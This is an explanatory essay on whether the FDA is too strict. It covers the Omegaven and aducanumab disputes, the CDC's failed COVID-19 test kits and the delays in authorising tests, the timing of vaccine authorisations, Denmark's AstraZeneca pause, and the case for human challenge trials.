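In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cost about $56,000 per year. It removed amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brain, but there was little evidence that it slowed memory loss. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped the main trials early because they seemed likely to fail, and the FDA's outside advisers had opposed approval. The agency used accelerated approval, a faster route that accepts an indirect sign of benefit. An article in *The Atlantic* presented the decision as evidence that the FDA's standards had slipped.

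Scott Alexander replied in *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab* (2021). He agreed that aducanumab was probably useless but thought the FDA was still much too strict. Accelerated approval had begun with AIDS drugs, which save tens of thousands of lives per year. Alexander guessed that getting them a few years sooner had prevented a hundred thousand deaths, enough to justify approving a lot of useless drugs. He thought the worst losses were probably treatments that nobody develops because the trials cost too much. He did not think FDA staff were stupid, and he thought they carried out their mandate about as well as anyone could. Under that mandate, the public would demand that they be punished for a bad approval but ignore any number of deaths from delay.

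Much of the essay was about COVID-19 tests, but Alexander argued that the FDA's failures extended beyond the pandemic. "Every single thing the FDA does is like this," he wrote. His example was a treatment for babies who cannot digest food and have to be fed through a vein. The approved fluid often damaged their livers, while Omegaven, a European fluid made with fish oil, seemed not to. According to Alexander, everyone knew this, but the FDA kept Omegaven from nearly all American babies for twenty years.

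Kevin Drum, a liberal blogger, checked the story against a speech by Kathleen Gura, who had done more than almost anyone to bring Omegaven to American patients. In *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*, Drum gives a very different history:

- **2002:** The FDA grants Gura emergency permission to import Omegaven for one patient.
- **2004–05:** A few babies do well on it. The FDA suggests that Gura apply for a regular research permit, and grants it.
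- **2006:** A journal publishes the results after about a dozen rejections.
- **2007:** Gura uses the press to put pressure on the manufacturer, which had not wanted to sell Omegaven in the United States.
- **2012:** The manufacturer finally applies for approval, and the FDA gets it to widen the application so that doctors can use Omegaven to prevent liver disease as well as treat it.
- **2014:** Researchers in Hong Kong publish a controlled trial, and the FDA decides not to require another.
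- **2018:** The FDA approves Omegaven.

Most of the delay came before anyone had asked for approval, and Gura remembered the FDA as one of her few allies.

Alexander corrected the essay and listed the errors on his public page of mistakes. In *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story*, he accepted that the delay was more like five to ten years than twenty, and that what he had called a "loophole" at a Boston hospital was an ordinary research permit. But he still thought the story counted against the FDA. He compared the agency to an imaginary board that must approve every news article after years of expensive studies. If a reporter discovered lead in a city's water, children would still be drinking it ten years later, and the fault would lie with the approval rule even if the board's staff were kind and helpful and did nothing wrong.

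This is a reasonable argument about the law, and Omegaven fits it well, because a company has little reason to pay for trials of a fluid that so few babies need. But the essay had made a different argument, presenting the case as a typical example of the FDA doing something stupid. Alexander had picked up the story from bloggers who disliked the agency. Yudkowsky had made it a central example in *Inadequate Equilibria*, and Alexander had heard it so often that he thought he could tell it from memory. The case became famous among critics because it was so outrageous, which makes it a poor guide to what the FDA usually does.

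A reader found another mistake. Alexander had written that, according to Isakov and her colleagues, the FDA might be slightly too aggressive on a tiny number of diseases but was "still much too conservative" overall. The reader pointed out that the study covered only leading causes of early death. Most of those are severe, so the usual standard was bound to look too strict for most of them, and Alexander could not generalize from them to everything the FDA regulates. Alexander thanked the reader for the correction.

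The essay's main proposal was to separate the decisions that FDA approval combines. The agency might give drugs between one and five stars, so that specialists could prescribe a two-star drug but insurers would have to cover only five-star drugs. Alexander believed that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had to cover whatever the FDA approved, but in 2022 it agreed to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Very few people took the drug, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. Without any change in the law, the government had let doctors prescribe a doubtful drug while declining to buy it for everyone, which was roughly what Alexander wanted.

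### The case for the FDA

Defenders usually begin with thalidomide, and critics reply that the case doesn't justify the requirements added in 1962. As the Cato Institute (2024) points out, the FDA had not rejected the drug but was still reviewing it, and some experts think it would have passed even under the 1962 rules. Wardell and Lasagna agreed that the new requirements would not have prevented such a disaster. But Kelsey did keep the drug off the market, using the FDA's existing power to demand evidence of safety. Americans were also lucky that Europeans had taken it first. A country that approves drugs later can learn from what happens to patients elsewhere, so part of the benefit of the drug lag depended on foreign patients taking the risk first.

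The stronger argument for the 1962 law is that it removed drugs that didn't work. The FDA reviewed the medicines it had allowed since 1938, and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades, which casts serious doubt on Peltzman's assumption that doctors and patients would find out for themselves which drugs didn't work. Wardell and Lasagna counted the removal of ineffective drugs among the law's successes.

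The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), explained the agency's caution by its need to protect its reputation. Critics of the agency have a similar theory, but Carpenter thought the reputation helped patients as well as officials. Doctors prescribe new drugs partly because they trust the agency that approved them, and a few bad approvals could make them hesitate over good drugs too. Alexander made a similar point about vaccines, though he resented having to wait for the sake of the most suspicious members of the public. Carpenter had also found that the FDA approved drugs faster when patients' groups were wealthy and the disease was often in the news, so the agency does respond to the harm from delay when it is publicized.

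The drug lag has mostly disappeared. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's median review from 2001 to 2010 took 322 days, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the 190 new drugs that both agencies approved, 121 reached the United States first. On their page about Tommy, the critics credit the fees with bringing good drugs to patients sooner, without any rise in the share of drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But in 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

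There is fairly good evidence that from the 1960s to the 1980s Americans waited too long for many useful drugs, and that some of them died as a result. The case that the FDA costs more lives than it saves is much weaker. It would require comparing the FDA with having no such agency, but Wardell compared it with another regulator and Peltzman compared it with the FDA of earlier years. Since reviews became faster, critics have had to rely more on the argument that expensive trials keep some drugs from being developed at all. Those losses could be very large, but they are the hardest to count.

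### Too fast and too strict

By 2025 some critics were attacking the FDA as too strict and others as too lax. In the spring the Trump administration announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, which worried companies that had been paying fees for quick reviews. In June the FDA offered vouchers that would shorten reviews of selected drugs from ten to twelve months to one or two. People who already thought its standards were too low feared this would lead to careless or political approvals. A month later the agency refused to approve a melanoma treatment that had been tested without a comparison group, and cancer doctors and patients protested that it was keeping a drug that worked from dying people.

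In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. This is a step towards the methods that Isakov and her colleagues recommended, and it could allow smaller trials where there is already good evidence. Three statisticians welcomed the guidance in the medical journal *JAMA*. One of them explains in a blog post, *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), that they liked how it treats earlier knowledge as information to set out openly, whereas critics of Bayesian methods often see only personal belief. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), on the same blog, is less enthusiastic about the section on designing trials. The first approach in that section is to adjust a Bayesian trial until it has an acceptable Type I error rate, which is the chance that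 a useless drug passes. If that rate stays at the usual 2.5%, a useless drug will be as likely to pass a trial for pancreatic cancer as one for a mild disease.

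## Were regulators to blame for slow COVID-19 tests and vaccine approvals?

Before 2020, critics of the FDA mostly wrote about delays that harmed people with a particular disease. During the pandemic, a delay of a few weeks could harm almost anyone. Many of the charges that rationalists remember came from Scott Alexander, Alex Tabarrok and Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long weekly posts about COVID-19 had many readers on LessWrong:

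- In February 2020 the FDA kept American laboratories from using coronavirus tests that they had developed themselves.
- The one test it allowed, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), failed in many of the laboratories that received it, and they needed permission to work around the fault.
- The FDA held back cheap rapid tests by judging them as if they were laboratory tests.
- It took weeks to authorise vaccines after trials had shown that they worked.
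- It never authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine, and much of Europe stopped using that vaccine for no good reason.

In Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict*, Tabarrok approvingly reprinted Alexander's claim that the agency always behaves like this. When Alexander corrected the fish-oil story that went with the claim, Tabarrok added a note admitting the error but saying he still thought "the broad outline about the FDA system looks right".

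### A month with one test

Normally, American hospital and university laboratories could develop their own tests, and the FDA seldom interfered. That changed on 4 February 2020, when the health secretary declared that the emergency justified special rules for coronavirus tests. A laboratory now needed an emergency use authorization (EUA). To get one, it had to show a "reasonable belief" that its test may be effective. This standard is easier to meet than the FDA's usual one for products on the market, but still stricter than no review.

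The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a watchdog for both the FDA and the CDC, later investigated what went wrong. The main events come from two of its reports, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) and *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023):

- **10 January:** China publishes the genetic sequence of the virus, and the CDC starts designing a test.
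- **20 January:** The CDC confirms the first American case.
- **4 February:** The FDA authorises the CDC's test, one day after receiving the complete application.
- **10 February:** The CDC tells the FDA that ten public health laboratories have a problem with one component of the test. Two days later the number is 26.
- **21 February:** The FDA asks how many of these laboratories are using the test, and learns that only seven are.
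- **24 February:** The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some of them use their own tests.
- **26 February:** The FDA lets laboratories leave out the faulty component.
- **28 February:** By this date the CDC has sent out an improved kit.
- **29 February:** The FDA authorises a test from New York State, and lets qualified laboratories start testing before they apply.
- **March:** Supply grows quickly, with more than a million tests released in the first week and more than ten million in the third.

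So for 25 days the whole country had one authorised test, and for 16 of those days the FDA knew that some laboratories couldn't use it. The critics were also right about the paperwork. The FDA had long required applications on paper, and did not accept all of them by email until February 2020. To get an authorisation, a developer also had to check its test against samples of the virus, which most could not obtain until mid- to late March. The HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed developers, and 173 of the 226 who had looked for such material said it was a challenge to get. One wrote that before 29 February the obstacles "were so high that we could not apply". The 237 respondents were volunteers from a list of 967 email addresses, so the results may not apply to developers in general.

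But the FDA had only one complete test application at the start of February, and it approved that one in a day. Letters from laboratories later showed that many did not know they could apply for approval of their own tests.

### Why the CDC's kit failed

The CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000–300,000 a year. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the lab was not set up to manufacture test kits and had no written procedures for doing so. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time. As a result, the same person managed the project, took part in every stage, and then had to find out why the kits had failed.

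The team had no samples of the virus and needed viral material to check the kit. Outside manufacturers couldn't supply any for at least two weeks, so another CDC laboratory made it while also making the kit's ingredients in the same limited space. The laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can make a test look positive when the patient's sample contains no virus. In December 2021 CDC scientists concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused false positives, and that a design flaw may have caused others.

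The staff could have caught the problem before shipping the kits, but they were using two incompatible document systems and about four versions of the quality checks. The version they used on the first batch differed from the one in the application to the FDA, and they shipped the kits before completing the checks.

G2 Intelligence's *CDC Knowingly Shipped Flawed COVID-19 Test Kits to Public Labs* summarises a more damaging account by National Public Radio, in which a CDC scientist discovered a high failure rate on 6 February and the agency shipped the kits anyway. The inspector general reports that, according to the CDC's analysis, staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. This difference bears on whether somebody made a reckless decision or nobody was properly in charge. There is good evidence for the latter, since the CDC's laboratory task force passed on progress reports but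 did not oversee the work.

### Poor tests reach the market

Critics wanted the FDA to let laboratories use their own tests, and it began doing so on 29 February. Once a qualified laboratory had checked its test and notified the agency, it could start testing patients immediately and had 15 working days to apply for authorisation. Seven laboratories used this route in the first week, and 245 had used it by 11 May.

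Many of the tests were flawed. One of the first seven laboratories withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems in how they had designed or checked their tests. The FDA later examined 125 applications for tests of this kind and found such problems in 82. Meanwhile, laboratories were giving patients results, sometimes for weeks or months before anyone reviewed the test.

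The FDA went further with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. From 16 March, companies could sell them without ever applying for authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some sold with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or were FDA-approved. The agency began requiring applications in May, and by November it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of tests that companies could sell. FDA officials have since called the March policy "flawed".

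Even a fairly accurate antibody test can mislead people when few of them have had the disease. Suppose 500 people out of 10,000 have been infected, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a positive result to 5% of everyone else. Then 450 people will test positive correctly and 475 will test positive wrongly, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. Some people with false positives may take risks because they think they are immune.

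This is a serious objection to abolishing review, but it doesn't show that the FDA should have kept its February rules. A laboratory that validated its test poorly may still have had a useful test, and the alternative in February was often no test. If a mediocre test finds 800 out of 1,000 infected people, 200 get false reassurance, but without a test none of the 1,000 learn that they are infected. The inspector general could not determine how many people used the poor tests or whether public health suffered. The antibody tests are much stronger evidence for review, since they could not have helped find current infections.

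Relaxing the rules also had a limited effect. The FDA offered commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests a similar shortcut on 16 March, but few took it. One manufacturer that did found that insurers would not pay for a test without an emergency use authorisation. Authorised tests also had some protection against lawsuits.

Rapid tests, which came later, detect proteins from the virus instead of its genetic material and usually miss more infections than laboratory tests do. Tabarrok and others argued that this mattered little if people could test themselves cheaply and often, because an imperfect result in 15 minutes is more useful than a perfect one after five days. The FDA did not publish an application template for these tests until 11 May 2020, and one developer complained that reviewers kept asking for new data. This gives some support to the charge that the FDA delayed rapid tests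 in the first months, but the inspector general's review stopped in May, before most of the debate about home tests.

### Was strictness the main fault?

The FDA's rules were dangerous mainly because the United States relied on one supplier of tests, the CDC. Laboratories would have had much less need to use their own tests if the CDC's kit had worked or if a manufacturer had been ready with another. Officials had no plan for what to do if the kit failed. When it did, the rules made things worse by barring laboratories that might have filled the gap from using their own tests.

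Poor communication added to the delay. The FDA dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that used the tests, so it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing until it learned otherwise from the press. On 21 February the CDC admitted that only seven were, but it assured the FDA that these seven and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

The two agencies had been talking regularly through a task force set up in 2019 after problems with Zika virus tests. It held its first COVID-19 meeting on 15 January and then generally met every week. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* describes useful work by the group, such as making instructions clearer. But the group's job was to help laboratories use tests that the FDA had already authorised. No single federal body was responsible for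 the whole process of getting enough tests to the public.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found similar gaps. In January 2021 it recommended that the health department publish a comprehensive national testing strategy. In 2022 it recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would allow unauthorised tests in an emergency and when it would stop allowing them.

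The FDA's critics would welcome some of the HHS Office of Inspector General's proposals. The office suggested that the government consider certifying good laboratories before an emergency, so that they could use their own tests without an EUA. It also suggested signing contracts with manufacturers in advance and checking all tests in a central programme, which would require more government. A country with strict rules and no backup supplier needs both looser rules and a more active government, which is close to Tyler Cowen's argument about state capacity.

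### Vaccine authorisation in late 2020

The charge about vaccines is harder to assess, because the delays were shorter and the FDA had better reasons for them. In October 2020 the agency told companies that it wanted trials to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Most known side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The FDA also had a political reason for the delay, because President Trump had been pressing for a vaccine before the November election, and the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they would take one had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September.

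Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine was more than 90% effective. They reached the two-month mark later that month and applied to the FDA on 20 November. The FDA's staff reanalysed the data, outside advisers discussed it at a public meeting on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. British regulators, who had been reviewing data as it came in since October, authorised it on 2 December.

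| Vaccine | Results announced | UK authorisation | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 9 November | 2 December | 11 December |
| Moderna | 16 November | 8 January | 18 December |
| AstraZeneca | 23 November | 30 December | Never |

The United States authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days after Britain did and Moderna's three weeks before. Britain had little reason to hurry with Moderna's, though, because it did not expect any doses until spring.

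A common estimate of how many lives would have been saved by authorising the vaccine nine days earlier is too high, because it assumes that authorisation protects everybody at once. It multiplies the nine days by the number of deaths per day, which gives 27,000 at 3,000 deaths a day, roughly the US rate at the worst of that winter. A better estimate multiplies the number of people who would have been protected sooner by the days gained, their daily risk of dying and the effectiveness of the vaccine. Suppose three million old people, each with a daily risk of one in 15,000, had got a 90% effective vaccine nine days earlier. That would have saved about 1,600 lives. If manufacturers could have moved up the whole schedule, so that ten million such people gained nine days, the figure would be 5,400.

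Even 1,600 deaths is a lot to accept for a public meeting and a second look at the data, unless these persuaded many more people to take the vaccine. Nobody knows whether they did. Saving far more lives would have required getting the trial results sooner, perhaps by deliberately infecting volunteers.

Two months of follow-up can also miss a very rare side effect. If a vaccine causes a dangerous reaction in one person out of 40,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only about a 39% chance of including any cases. A side effect of about that frequency soon appeared in Europe.

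### Denmark and the AstraZeneca vaccine

On 11 March 2021 Denmark paused use of AstraZeneca's vaccine for two weeks after reports of unusual blood clots in recipients. It was too early to tell whether the vaccine was responsible, and the Danish Health Authority (2021) called the pause a precaution, even though "we need all the vaccine doses we can get". Norway and Iceland also paused it, and Germany, France, Italy and others followed within days. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, replied that nobody had confirmed a link and that people should still get vaccinated.

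A week later, Mowshowitz called the suspensions "ludicrously stupid". He argued that the vaccine did not cause clots, because vaccinated people had no more of them than expected in the general population, and that officials who searched through enough conditions, age groups and countries were bound to find something that looked alarming. He also argued that the vaccine would be worth using even if every reported clot was real and fatal. He cited a rough calculation that the pause would lead to 1,785 deaths and could prevent at most six.

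He was wrong about the clots. The total number was not unusual, but one rare kind was, in which clots block the veins that drain the brain while the patient is short of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency reported 12 cases of clots in these veins among people under 50, when it would have expected 1.35. Chance alone would produce that many about once in 45 million times, so searching through a thousand conditions would not explain it. The expected number came from before the pandemic, however, and COVID-19 can itself cause clots. If the true figure was three times higher, 12 cases would turn up about once in a thousand times, and a wide search could easily have found them by luck. More cases settled the matter. In April the agency listed the clots as a "very rare side effect", as Geddes (2021) explains in *What is the blood clotting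 disorder the AstraZeneca vaccine has been linked to?*

His other argument does not depend on whether the clots were real. A critic in a later online discussion replied that, according to Denmark's official calculations, the country was better off without the vaccine because it had few COVID-19 deaths and plenty of alternatives. The critic had not had time to check those calculations properly.

*Vedr. fortsat udrulning af COVID-19 vaccine i Danmark uden Vaxzevria* (2021), a memo by the Danish Health Authority (Sundhedsstyrelsen), estimates from Danish and Norwegian records that about one in 40,000 people under 65 who received Vaxzevria, AstraZeneca's vaccine, got a clot in the veins of the brain. It assumes that 20–40% of these cases would be fatal, which it converts to one death for every 100,000 to 160,000 people vaccinated, although 20% would give one in 200,000. Denmark had given the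 vaccine to about 150,000 people and had two cases with the full set of symptoms, one of them fatal.

As for the benefits, Sundhedsstyrelsen (2021) expected in an earlier memo that 35 to 175 people would die with COVID-19 in the five weeks from 11 March to 15 April. It did not calculate how many of them the vaccine could have saved, but judged the number to be small because hospital admissions and deaths were already low. It added in a footnote that most deaths in the epidemic had been among old people, who were not due to receive AstraZeneca's vaccine.

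A rough calculation can supply the missing sum. By mid-April Denmark would have had enough stored vaccine to give 200,000 people a first dose. At the authority's rate, those doses would cause one or two deaths from clots. If a tenth of the COVID-19 deaths were among the roughly 4.6 million Danes under 65, protecting 200,000 of them for those five weeks would have saved less than one life. Protecting 200,000 people over 65 instead would have saved between 5 and 27. These estimates don't account for infections that vaccinated people would otherwise have passed on, or for Denmark having already vaccinated many of its oldest citizens, who were at most risk.

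So Denmark's decision was defensible for the people it planned to vaccinate, but the same calculation supports giving the vaccine to older people who would otherwise have had to wait. Britain kept using the vaccine and in April began offering people under 30 a different one, which avoided much of the risk without wasting doses.

In April Denmark became the first country to drop the AstraZeneca vaccine entirely, which set back its vaccination programme by three weeks, according to CPH Post's *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine*. The Danish Health Authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, agreed with European regulators that the benefits generally outweighed the risks. He said in the authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* that he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine" in "a violent third outbreak"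 with hospitals under pressure. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore much stronger against countries where the epidemic was worse and older people were still waiting. Most of them resumed within days, so the pause probably did little direct harm, but it may also have put people off the vaccine. Even in Denmark, where trust in the authorities was high, the Danish Health Authority considered a scenario in which people's willingness to take it fell to 40% of its previous level.

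Mowshowitz thought the United States had done even more harm by leaving tens of millions of doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine in warehouses. The FDA did not reject the vaccine, because AstraZeneca never completed an application. But the agency had made clear that it wanted results from an American trial, which did not arrive until March 2021. The government could still have sent the doses abroad without FDA approval for domestic use. It agreed in March to lend about four million to Mexico and Canada, and in April it promised to share up to 60 million with other countries.

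## Could human challenge trials have brought COVID-19 vaccines sooner?

Pfizer and Moderna began their final vaccine trials on 27 July 2020 and had no results until November, because they had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus by chance. Many rationalists thought researchers should have infected willing volunteers on purpose, in human challenge trials. Some came to see the lack of such trials as a worse failure than any slow approval.

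### Waiting for infections

A vaccine normally goes through three phases of testing. In the first two, researchers give it to fairly small groups to look for side effects, choose a dose and check that it produces an immune response. In phase 3, they give thousands of people the vaccine and thousands more a placebo, send everyone home, and compare how many in each group get infected.

A Phase 3 trial finishes sooner where the virus is spreading faster. Suppose 15,000 people receive the placebo, and the researchers need 100 infections among them to judge the vaccine. If 1% of unprotected people catch the virus each month, the trial will have enough infections in about three weeks. If lockdowns cut the rate to 0.1%, it will take almost seven months.

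The speed of a challenge trial doesn't depend on how fast the virus is spreading. Suppose researchers give 50 people the vaccine and 50 a placebo, then drip the virus into everyone's nose. If the virus infects 80% of unprotected people, there will be 40 infections in the placebo group within about two weeks. A vaccine that halved the risk would leave 20 in the vaccine group, and a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance. Researchers had already used challenge trials for influenza, malaria, typhoid and cholera.

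### The case for infecting volunteers

In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing phase 3 trials with two smaller studies (*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*). Researchers would first find a dose of virus that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then use that dose to test the vaccine on about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45, who would stay in isolation. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 other people, including the old and the sick, would receive it in an ordinary study, mainly to check its short-term safety. Eyal and his colleagues estimated that this might bring a vaccine several months sooner and save thousands of lives, "or conceivably millions".

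Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith argued that informed adults may accept danger to help others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. They also thought the added risk would be small, because the volunteers would be young, doctors would watch them closely, and those from badly affected areas would probably catch the virus anyway. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because people who avoided infection until a vaccine arrived might never catch the virus, and there would be more such people if the trial succeeded.

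Early Chinese data suggested that about 0.03% of infected young people died, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022), a history of these decisions. At that rate, a trial that infected 100 people would have about a 3% chance of killing one. By the autumn, British data put the risk of death for a healthy 30-year-old at 1 in 250,000, which would lower the chance of a death in the trial to 1 in 2,500. No similarly reassuring estimate was available for long COVID, which doctors were only beginning to understand.

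Josh Morrison, who had founded a group for kidney donors, and Sophie Rose, a biology graduate, read about the idea and started 1Day Sooner in March 2020 to represent people who wanted to volunteer. By October more than 38,500 had signed up. In July the group organised an open letter to the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, asking the agency to prepare for challenge trials. The 125 signatories included 15 Nobel laureates. *1Day Sooner — General Support (May 2020)* (2020) describes an early grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, which gave another $600,000 in November.

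### A wartime approach

At the end of 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the much bolder claim, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, that a well-run civilisation would have tested and approved the first vaccines by March or April of that year. It would have used challenge trials, he wrote, and spent trillions of dollars on factories during the tests. He thought this "WWII-style" effort would have saved millions of lives.

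Aaronson answered three objections in advance. The first was that the vaccines might be unsafe, and he replied that the victims of a bad vaccine should count equally with the 10,000 people then dying of COVID-19 every day. The second was that haste would put the public off. He suggested selling the vaccines during phase 3 to anyone who wanted them, so that reluctant people could see their neighbours come to no harm. The third was that a quick vaccine might have re-elected Donald Trump, and he answered that even a very bad president can be right about something. But he also admitted "there's an excellent chance that I'm wrong", since so many experts disagreed, and asked readers to explain why.

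Some of their explanations were good. One commenter pointed out that Moderna's first trial, which ran until June, had found too many bad reactions at the highest dose, so the company used a smaller one afterwards. Researchers running a challenge trial in March would have had to guess the dose. Others noted that experimental vaccines against SARS, a related virus, had made some later infections worse, and that companies had to build new factories for Pfizer and Moderna's new type of vaccine.

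Another commenter offered Russia as proof that a government could move faster. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before phase 3, but the commenter said it had trouble with mass production and started the rollout only in December. If that is right, skipping phase 3 saved Russia very little time.

### The British trial

Britain was the only country to infect volunteers with the coronavirus during the emergency. By May 2020, Kate Bingham, who led the government's Vaccine Taskforce, had asked a respiratory disease specialist to explore the idea. The government announced £33.6 million for such trials that October. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, the volunteers entered the study between 6 March and 8 July 2021. The first entered three months after Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine.

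*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann, Kalinova and others, 2022) reports the results. Researchers gave 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 a tiny dose of virus through the nose. The dose was ten times the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it, and *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* describes it as the lowest dose that researchers could measure in this way. Two volunteers turned out to have antibodies already, and 18 of the other 34 (53%) became infected.

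None of the volunteers had a serious adverse event. Sixteen of the infected volunteers had mild to moderate symptoms, and 15 partly or completely lost their sense of smell or found it distorted. Killingley, Mann and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, that five still had some disturbance of smell after 180 days. The doctors had antibody treatment ready in case anyone became seriously ill, but did not need it.

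The study's purpose was to find a usable dose, the step Eyal and his co-authors had wanted to finish before any vaccine was ready. It did not test a vaccine, and its 36 participants were too few to establish that infection was safe. The researchers also calculated that testing people twice a week would detect an infection before the person had produced 70–80% of their live virus, which supports Alex Tabarrok's case for cheap, frequent rapid tests.

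### How much time could challenge trials have saved?

*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful published estimate. It compares a challenge trial with an adaptive phase 3 trial, in which statisticians check the results at intervals and end the trial once the answer is clear. In the simulations, work on both trials began on 1 August 2020, the vaccine was 50% effective, and the United States could give ten million doses per day as soon as it was licensed. The table shows how many more American deaths the challenge trial would have prevented than the adaptive trial. A negative number means the adaptive trial would have prevented more.

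| Time to set up the challenge trial | Lockdowns keep infections low | People take more care when deaths rise | States partly reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 966 | 8,487 | 16,077 |
| 60 days | 700 | −1,326 | −491 |
| 90 days | 495 | −8,291 | −13,849 |
| 120 days | 337 | −13,140 | −24,374 |

In the simulations, a challenge trial that took about two months to set up lost its advantage unless infections stayed low. Britain, whose government was the most enthusiastic about the idea, took about ten months. Phase 3 also went faster than the simulations predicted, because the epidemic got much worse in the autumn. Even with a 30-day set-up, the simulated challenge trial needed 101 days to get a result, followed by 120 days for paperwork and review. Pfizer announced its phase 3 result 105 days after it began enrolling volunteers.

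These comparisons are a little unfair to the advocates, who wanted preparations to start in March. An earlier start could have shortened some steps but not others:

- **Making the virus.** Researchers had to choose a strain, manufacture it to medical standards and find a safe dose. They could have done all this while the vaccines were still in phases 1 and 2.
- **Measuring whether the vaccine works.** This is where a challenge trial saves the most time, though volunteers must still receive both doses and wait for immunity to develop.
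- **Checking safety.** Thousands of people must take the vaccine, and nobody can observe two months of side effects in less than two months.
- **Finding out whether it protects older people.** Young volunteers cannot answer this. Researchers could have compared antibody levels in young and old, but in 2020 they did not know what level was enough.
- **Manufacturing doses.** A faster trial helps only if there is vaccine to give people when it ends.

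If the challenge virus had been ready on 27 July, when Pfizer started phase 3, a challenge trial could have had a result in early to mid-September, about two months sooner than phase 3 did. This timeline allows three weeks between Pfizer's two doses, another week for immunity to develop, and two weeks to watch for infections.

Waiting for safety data would then have used up most of that gain. If the first 3,000 people in phase 3 had received their second dose by the end of August, they would have completed two months of follow-up around 1 November. With the same three weeks for review, the FDA could have authorised the vaccine about three weeks earlier than it did, or about seven weeks earlier if it had accepted one month of follow-up.

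The method used earlier for the nine-day gap between Britain and the United States also gives a rough estimate of how many lives a challenge trial could have saved. If three million old Americans had gained three weeks of protection that winter, about 3,600 fewer would have died, and seven weeks would have saved about 9,000. For ten million people, the figures would be 12,000 and 30,000. Other countries would have benefited too. So a well-prepared challenge trial might have saved thousands of American lives, and possibly tens of thousands. To save millions, as Aaronson hoped, the world would also have needed billions of doses many months sooner.

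The larger figures depend on how much vaccine was available and how quickly officials used it. In a note added to his essay on 1 January 2021, Aaronson pointed out that the Trump administration had promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but had vaccinated fewer than three million, while most of the doses sat in storage.

### Who decided against them?

Regulators are hard to blame for the lack of a challenge trial. The FDA wanted direct evidence that a vaccine worked, but was willing to consider challenge trials if ordinary ones became impossible. No company completed a challenge trial, so the FDA never had to rule on one. Britain's medicines regulator did not classify the British challenge study as a clinical trial, because the study tested no medicine.

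Ethics committees did not stop the trial either. A specialist British committee approved it, and in May 2020 the World Health Organization published eight criteria under which such studies could be acceptable. Individual ethicists were more divided. A blog post from Albert Einstein College of Medicine (2020) objected that the criteria omitted the long-standing requirement that doctors have an accepted treatment for the disease. Kahn, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *For now, it's unethical to use human challenge studies*, doubted that challenge trials would be much faster when phase 3 was already under way and the virus was widespread. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that the risk could be justified only if there was some expectation, not just a possibility, of getting vaccines to people sooner. The last two objections depend on predictions about speed and supply,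 and Kahn's prediction was largely correct.

Scientists also worried about what a small trial of young people would miss. Haseltine's *Human COVID-19 Vaccine Trials Are Unnecessary, Uninformative, and Unethical* stresses that responses to most vaccines decline sharply with age. *Vaccine-enhanced disease* warns that a short trial might miss the harm from a vaccine that makes infections worse only after immunity has begun to fade. But it adds that if the harm appeared quickly, a challenge trial would reveal it after injuring far fewer people than a phase 3 trial would.

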